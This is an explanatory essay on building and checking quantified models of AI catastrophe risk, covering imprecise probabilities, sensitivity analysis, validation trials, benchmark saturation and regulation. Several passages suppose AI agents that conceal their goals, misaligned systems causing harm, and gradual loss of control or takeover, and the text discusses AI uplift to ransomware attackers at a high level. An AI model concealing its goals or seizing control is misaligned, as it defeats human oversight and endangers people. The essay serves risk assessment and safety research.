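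SaferAI's cyber models measure harm in US dollars. This works well for ransomware but less well for state spying, where the main harm may be that a government learns another's military plans. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. That is a reasonable limit, but one of the two catastrophes on the MTAIR map is a gradual loss of control in which nobody seizes power. If modellers quantify only what happens in distinct steps, their totals will leave out gradual catastrophes, and readers may be wrongly reassured.

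### Whether unprecedented events have an exact probability

Some critics think it is a mistake to give any exact probability of AI catastrophe. For many Bayesians, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it happens, so a probability of 23% means a price of 23 cents. The critics argue that with so little evidence, no one has a reason to prefer 23 cents to 24, or perhaps to 10.

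The statistician Peter Walley developed the best-known alternative in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In his theory, a person's lower probability is the most they would pay for the ticket, and their upper probability is the least they would accept for selling it. Someone with probabilities of 5% and 40% would buy at 4 cents and sell at 45 cents, but needn't do either at 20 cents. The gap is wide when there is little evidence and narrows as evidence accumulates.

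For repeated trials, one of Walley's models has a simple form. After N trials in which the event happened n times, and with a constant s that sets how cautious the model is:

lower = n / (N + s)

upper = (n + s) / (N + s)

With s = 2, the researcher who saw 50 violations in 100 trials has a range of 49% to 51%, while the one with no data has a range of 0% to 100%. The model therefore distinguishes ignorance from a well-supported 50%. After the ten further trials, the second researcher's range narrows to 67% to 83%.

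A formula that bounds a probability using only trial results gives a range of 0% to 100% for AI takeover, because there have been no trials. Any trials would come too late for the estimate to be useful. A modeller can narrow the range by argument, but must then justify both ends. Ranges also widen quickly, in relative terms, when multiplied. If three steps each have a conditional probability between 30% and 70%, their combined probability is between 2.7% and 34%.

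Bayesians reply that people still have to act. Suppose a regulator believes that delaying an AI system is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 5%, and she puts that risk between 1% and 20%. Walley's theory allows her either to delay or not. A Bayesian will say that either choice treats the risk as above or below 5%, so she might as well have thought about which it was.

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga sharpened this reply. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if a certain event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Yet someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80% may decline both, because each loses money on average at one end of the range. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

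Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would plan for both bets together and take both. The main disagreement is over whether declining the first bet can justify treating the second differently when you have learned nothing new about the event. Elga thinks it can't. Someone who thinks rational choice applies to whole plans can accept ranges without giving up the $5.

Bayesians also point out that they can represent ignorance without giving up exact probabilities, by using the second-order distributions described in the previous section. This works well for the two researchers, but it is less convincing when there are no data, because the shape of the distribution is also an exact choice. Someone with no idea of the risk might spread belief evenly from 0% to 100% and get an average of 50%. Someone equally ignorant might spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%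 and get an average of about 11%.

For a risk modeller, the two camps differ less in practice than in philosophy. If the whole range of probabilities lies above or below the threshold at which the decision would change, the modeller doesn't need an exact figure. If the threshold falls inside the range, the modeller should report that the decision depends on a judgement the evidence doesn't settle, and should state which probabilities would settle it.

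### The case for using numbers anyway

Verbal reasoning also has faults, and the most serious is that it is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues contrast a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" with one that it will rise tenfold. If damage barely changes, the tenfold forecast was wrong and the forecasters can look for the mistake. The "significantly" forecast is consistent with almost any outcome. This advantage of numbers is greatest for cyber misuse, where people can count attacks each year. But a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 is also hard to refute, since one outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong.

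Vague words are also difficult to enforce. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which AI companies use to describe a capability that should trigger precautions. The phrase refers to a real danger but has no agreed measure, so two companies could apply it to the same test result and reach opposite conclusions. The US aviation regulator instead sets a numerical limit, which engineers may disagree with but will understand in the same way. Failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues calculate as one such failure in about 114,000 aircraft-years.

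Numbers also reveal disagreement that words hide. If each member of Kent's board had written down a figure, they would have found out how much they disagreed before they issued the report. Kent was as troubled by the members' failure to understand one another as by their failure to communicate with readers, since this was already the board's twenty-ninth estimate.

Finally, a verbal argument makes the same assumptions as a numerical one, but they are harder to see. A reader who finds each of five necessary steps "likely" may conclude that the outcome is likely too, although at Kent's 75% per step its probability is less than one in four. An essayist who calls the risk of AI takeover "low" has also assumed something about routes nobody has thought of and about how much the steps depend on each other. A critic can find and replace the zero that SaferAI's models use for unmodelled routes, but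 it is much harder to find and replace the assumptions behind a word like "low".

These advantages depend on readers seeing how the figure was produced. On its own, 10.6% is probably worse than Mira's original paragraph, because it leaves out her reasons and suggests more precision.

### Ranges, bands and reasons that stay attached

One compromise is to estimate in broad bands. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted the risk assessment methods of the nuclear industry to AI, and Murray and colleagues summarise how their framework works. Instead of exact probabilities, assessors choose a likelihood band from a scale that spans orders of magnitude and a severity level that runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A matrix combines the two into one of ten risk levels. To estimate likelihood, the framework suggests a short chain:

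P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

According to Jackson and colleagues, the assessors use standard descriptions of each level and record their assumptions, which makes assessments easier to compare.

Bands prevent false precision, and they suit loss of control, where an expert may be able to tell 1% from 10% but not 10% from 13%. However, combining bands loses information. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten. Three probabilities of 50% and three of 15% would all fall in the band from 10% to 100%, but their products are 12.5% and 0.3%. Bands also exaggerate small differences near a boundary. An estimate of 9.9% falls in the band below Mira's 10.6%, while Jonas's 14.9% falls in the same band as hers. It is usually better to calculate with the finer estimates and report the result as a band.

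Budescu's advice for climate reports would work equally well for AI. He recommends that a probability word always appear with a numerical range, and that authors narrow the usual range when their evidence allows. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. He and his co-authors also recommend using probability words mainly for precisely defined events, because readers may disagree about what "very unlikely" means or what counts as a "large and abrupt" change. The clarity test requires the same precision, and it applies equally to a term like "takeover".

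None of this keeps the reasons. For that, each probability needs a short record of its own. The record for Jonas's extra arrow might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | Chance of takeover after an ignored failure: 60% if the agents conceal their goals, 20% if they don't |
| Plausible range | 30% to 80%, and 10% to 40% |
| Source | The passage's sentence about failures that end without disaster |
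| Status | Jonas's reading, which the author has not confirmed |
| Reason | Companies that get away with a failure give their agents more money and computers |
| Strongest objection | A failure may also make customers and insurers more careful |
| What would change it | Evidence of what companies did after earlier AI incidents |

Mira's figures are the low ends of the plausible ranges, so anyone can switch to her model by changing two numbers. The record also includes the objection, although the calculation doesn't use it. Each record takes a few minutes to fill in, so a graph of thirteen probabilities would take an afternoon at most. For a network with hundreds of entries, this would be a serious burden, and a modeller might sensibly write full records only for the probabilities that noticeably change the total.

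## Checking a risk model and deciding what it can be used for

A risk model can be wrong even if every probability in it is carefully documented. Nobody can check the model against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but people can test parts of it, for example by checking whether the estimators paid attention or whether the conclusion holds when the inputs change. Failing such a test is good evidence against the model, but passing all of them doesn't show that its overall estimate is right.

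### Planting errors and removing evidence

One easy test is to plant mistakes and see whether a reviewer finds them. SaferAI's falsification trial used the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues describe it in detail in their methodology paper.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
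| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer leaned towards the original figure each time. However, the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. The published log also covers only the three falsified steps, so we can't tell how often he objected to the other nine. Someone who objected to six of the twelve steps at random would catch all three falsified steps about one time in eleven. A stronger trial would use several reviewers and count their false alarms.

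These errors would have been hard to spot from the total, so reviewers have to check each step. Two of them made the attack look easier and one made it look harder. Together they would have lowered the model's expected damage from $102 million a year to about $62 million, which isn't obviously absurd.

The modeller can also remove a piece of evidence and ask for the estimate again. If the answer doesn't change, the estimator probably wasn't using that evidence. Simulated panels did much worse at filling in missing benchmark scores once researchers hid the names and descriptions of the AI systems, so they had been using that information. But an estimator can pass this test and still use evidence badly, for example by jumping from 20% to 60% after reading one dramatic incident report. The test is also harder to run on people, who can't forget a report, so the modeller needs two groups, only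 one of which sees the report.

A third check is whether estimates move in the right direction, such as whether attackers do at least as well with a more capable AI system. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes failed this check. Passing it is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because estimates of 26%, 27% and 28% would pass as capability rises, and so would 26%, 50% and 90%. A failure may also result from the scale used to measure capability. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues point out that AI systems don't all solve benchmark tasks in the same order. A system that solves the thirtieth task but fails the twentieth has no exact place on a scale of difficulty.

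SaferAI also tested whether the choice of benchmark mattered. It took AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and asked the simulated experts how much each system would help an attacker, using one benchmark at a time. The two sets of answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence of consistency, although the test would not detect a bias that affects both sets equally.

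### A small sensitivity calculation

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. In the example from the first section, a company's tests produce a warning about a new AI system, and the chance of serious harm is 13% if nobody acts on the warning. The company's rule is again to cancel any release with a risk above 15%. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time, over invented ranges, while the others keep their original values.

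| Input | Original | Low and high values | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is misaligned | 20% | 5% and 50% | 5.2% and 20.2% |
| Warning, if misaligned | 80% | 60% and 95% | 11.3% and 14.0% |
| Warning, if not misaligned | 20% | 5% and 40% | 20.2% and 9.0% |
| Harm, if misaligned | 25% | 5% and 60% | 3.0% and 30.5% |
| Harm, if not misaligned | 1% | 0.1% and 3% | 12.6% and 14.0% |

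The company can leave two inputs alone, because neither the rate of correct warnings nor the risk from a harmless system takes the result above 15%. The chance that a misaligned system causes harm has the largest effect and is also the hardest to measure. The false-alarm rate has a smaller effect, but tests on safe systems could determine it.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations of changes that together alter the decision. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 23% instead of 20%, the false-alarm rate is 16% instead of 20%, and the chance of harm from a misaligned system is 28% instead of 25%. Each change alone leaves the risk below 15%, but all three together raise it to 17.2%, and the company should cancel the release. Analysts therefore also need to vary inputs together, as Monte Carlo simulation does.

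Sensitivity analysis also leaves the model's arrows unchanged, so Mira could have varied all eight of her probabilities without discovering Jonas's extra arrow, which raised the total from 10.6% to 14.9%. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are sparse, conclusions may shift a great deal across the plausible input values. In that case the modeller should report the range instead of defending one number.

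### Whether the ranking of factors holds

Participants in the workshop behind that paper also proposed checking whether the same factors remain most important when someone else makes the estimates. The ransomware study allows a small version of this check, using the human and simulated estimates of criminal groups and attempts for the most capable AI system. The Shapley method divides the increase in attacks between the two factors.

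| Panel | Attempts, compared with no AI | Share due to more groups | Share due to more attempts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 6 times | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 times | 69% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79 times | 66% | 34% |

The three panels disagree widely about the number of attacks but agree that new groups matter more than existing groups becoming busier. If deterring new groups and disrupting existing ones were equally effective and cost the same, all three panels would give a police force the same advice. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every panel read the same briefing and started from the same baseline of 10 groups. If the actual number is 25, the number of new groups falls and so does their share.

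### What outside data can confirm

The most convincing tests use data from outside the model. For example, one of Murray and colleagues' ransomware models implies that once AI systems can solve every BountyBench task, groups that both encrypt and steal data will each attack substantially more often. The researchers think the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear once AI systems reach that level, something in the model needs correcting.

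Finding the cause of a change in attacks will still be hard, because AI systems and criminals' behaviour both change from month to month. Murray and colleagues suggest recording the abilities of the best open and closed models at each date, since attackers can use either. Workshop participants said that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, which makes it difficult to check a model against past incidents. For instance, a model might match one of the two figures for how many ransomware victims pay and miss the other by almost a factor of two.

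A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers can publish the risk model's prediction, then give half of a group of novice hackers an AI system and compare the two halves. Murray and colleagues hope to take part in such studies. A correct prediction would support one step of the model, for one kind of attacker. It would provide much less support for the model's estimates about AI systems that don't exist yet, or for the steps that depend on highly skilled attackers, since nobody can recruit a government's best hackers for a trial.

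The absence of events is also data. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how high that risk can have been. Suppose a certain kind of attack hasn't happened for 20 years. If its annual probability had been 14%, there would have been only a 5% chance of that, so a model with a higher baseline needs a good explanation. The absence of an AI takeover isn't reassuring in the same way, because until recently no AI system could have attempted one.

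### Why the workshop preferred several models

The 22 workshop participants came close to a consensus that the field needs several models of the same risk. They also broadly agreed that benchmarks should match particular scenarios, and that modellers should update a model when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. They did not agree on how detailed a model should be, how often it would need updating, or what kind of validation would be good enough. The lack of agreement on validation is a serious gap because modellers can currently choose tests that their own models pass.

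Jackson and colleagues published these findings in September 2026. They describe degrees of agreement instead of reporting votes. The group includes the designers of both modelling methods that the paper compares, who have some reason to conclude that the field needs both. Their argument for using both is still good, because when models with different assumptions give similar answers, the answers depend less on any one assumption. When the answers differ, the difference shows which assumption to investigate.

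One proposal is to average the results of several risk models, as weather forecasters do. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight depends on how well it has predicted past events. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day and can keep correcting the weights. Modellers of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to use, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement, which would add another layer of opinion. Showing each model's results separately seems more useful for now.

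The paper also distinguishes between models whose estimates fall in the same order and models whose estimates are similar in size. For example, two models might estimate how much damage each of three defence programmes would prevent per year.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage with no programme | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Prevented by programme A | $40 million | $300 million |
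| Prevented by programme B | $25 million | $200 million |
| Prevented by programme C | $10 million | $50 million |

Both models rank A first, so a government that has already decided to buy one programme, and would pay the same price for any of them, should choose A whichever model is correct. If A costs $60 million and the government is still deciding whether to buy anything, the right choice depends on which model is correct, because A's benefits are worth less than its cost in Model 1 and much more than its cost in Model 2.

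### Lower bounds

If Jackson and colleagues are right that many current methods give only lower bounds, the resulting models are more useful for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is acceptably low. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1% chance of a disaster, and a model that covers only some of the routes to it gives 3%. The missing routes can only add to that, so the regulator already has a reason to act. If the model gives 0.4%, the regulator has learned very little about whether the total is below 1%.

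That reasoning assumes that the model doesn't exaggerate the risk from the scenarios it includes. SaferAI's cyber models may exaggerate it because they assume unrestricted access to AI and passive defenders. If the true figure for the modelled scenarios is 0.5% instead of 3%, the total could be below the limit. Modellers should therefore call a figure a lower bound only if the values they chose within each scenario are unlikely to overstate the risk, even when they have left other scenarios out.

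### Matching the use to the evidence

A model can be good enough for one decision but not for another. The judgements in the last column apply to the published cyber models, and models of loss of control are less developed.

| Use | What the model has to get right | Good enough now? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure next | Which uncertain input could change the decision | Often, since a mistake mainly wastes research time |
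| Ranking mitigations | The order of the options | Sometimes, if different models agree |
| Setting a threshold | The size of the risk and how much of the whole the model covers | Not yet |
| Clearing a release | An upper limit on the risk, including routes nobody drew | No |

Thresholds are hard to apply because a regulator sets a limit for a whole category of harm, while a model covers one scenario. Murray and colleagues propose working out the scenario's share of the category and scaling the limit down to match. Nobody has measured that share, and it can decide whether a model passes. If the limit is $10 billion of cyber damage a year and the scenario makes up 2% of the category, the scenario's limit is $200 million, and a model that estimates $150 million would pass. If the share is 1%, the limit is $100 million and the same model would fail.

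Approving a release requires even stronger evidence. Some developers use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and a risk model can supply evidence for it. But confidence in the conclusion falls quickly as the argument relies on more claims. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is only 82%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.95% sure of every claim, and a risk model with wide ranges can't provide that level of confidence.

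### When the benchmark wears out

The nine cyber models began going out of date within months. They define "current" AI as the AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench hacking puzzles. According to the website AI World, Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 already described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that leading systems' scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them. Anthropic uses 35 of the 40 puzzles, and Claude Mythos Preview later solved all of them on the first attempt.

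Murray and colleagues ruled out saturated benchmarks, and Cybench was not saturated when they chose it. Their panel's estimates are still usable, but the best AI systems now solve every Cybench puzzle. If the experts gave a step a 70% chance of success with an AI that solves every puzzle, the model will also give 70% for any better system, and a modeller should treat that figure as a minimum. Current systems have also reached the Cybench half of SaferAI's scenario in which AI solves every task, which was still hypothetical in 2025.

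The BountyBench score is harder to update. The cyber models use 12.5%, which *BountyBench* (2025) reports as the best result for finding unknown vulnerabilities. The best results were 67.5% for exploiting a vulnerability and 90% for repairing one. A criminal who learns about a flaw from someone else needs only to exploit it, so 12.5% may have understated how much AI could help with some steps even then. Today's systems would probably score much higher, so combining a 2026 Cybench score with a 2025 BountyBench score would not describe any real AI system.

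Saturation can also mislead people who compare systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which contributed to the confusion over which was better, although the April version was much better at developing attacks. Some results also came from an earlier version of Mythos that really was close to GPT-5.5, so a risk model should record which version of a system a score belongs to.

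One newer test, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), covers finding and repairing security bugs. The best score in early November 2026 was 80.4%, and the next two systems scored about 78%. But a modeller can't put an 80% score into a curve that experts drew for Cybench. The experts would have to make new estimates, at five levels for each parameter. A simulated panel could produce a first version cheaply, and its consistency across Cybench and BountyBench is modest evidence that this would work.

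A replacement should also resemble real attacks more closely. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that hacking puzzles may be approaching saturation and recommends tests with active defenders. It also reports that one AI model saved time and money by continuing from the progress a different model had made in the same system. A risk model that treats every attempt as a fresh start would leave this out, so it needs an arrow linking one attempt to the next as well as a new score.

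Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and the modeller's confidence in it. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result would then prompt someone to check the assumptions it affects. AI companies hold some of the most useful information, such as logs of how attackers use AI models, so an outside modeller may not find out that an assumption has failed until the attacks become public.

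### What the law asks for

Part of the demand for risk models comes from regulation. Developers of general-purpose AI can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories with the most advanced models commit to modelling systemic risks under Measure 3.3 of the code. The code lists cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers haven't agreed on which methods qualify.

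Two American states have related laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law sets a threshold for the size of a harm, but developers also need a probability to decide whether a risk is tolerable, and the law largely lets them choose how to assess risks.

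Developers' own frameworks have mostly set limits on what a model can do instead of limits on risk, as Murray and colleagues found in December 2025. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds as largely qualitative or tied to capabilities. Neither paper describes a full quantified risk model that a developer has published for its own system. The closest example, which Murray and colleagues summarise, is a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They studied more than 12,000 incidents to find the most expensive steps in cyberattacks, and proposed measuring how much AI lowers the cost of those steps. Their framework identifies where AI helps attackers most, but doesn't produce an expected annual loss.

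If developers publish such models, outsiders will need a way to check them. Some workshop participants thought that developers should build the basic models and independent evaluators should challenge them. They also said that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it. Participants favoured giving the public the general findings and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted bodies, because a precise account of how to carry out an attack could help attackers. Most readers would then have to accept numbers they can't examine. Publishing the model's structure and assumptions would partly solve this problem, and participants thought that a model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact values.

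### Questions for a reader

Someone who receives a quantified model of AI risk can learn a lot by asking its authors:

- What exactly has to happen for the event to count, by what date, and with which AI system?
- Which routes to the harm did you leave out, and did you choose cautious or pessimistic values for the rest?
- Which input changes the result most, and did it come from data, a person or a language model?
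- Does my decision depend on the size of the risk or only on the order of the options?
- Which benchmark scores does the model use, and what do the best systems score now?
- Who tried to find mistakes in it, and what did they find?
- What could happen in the next year that would make you change the figure?
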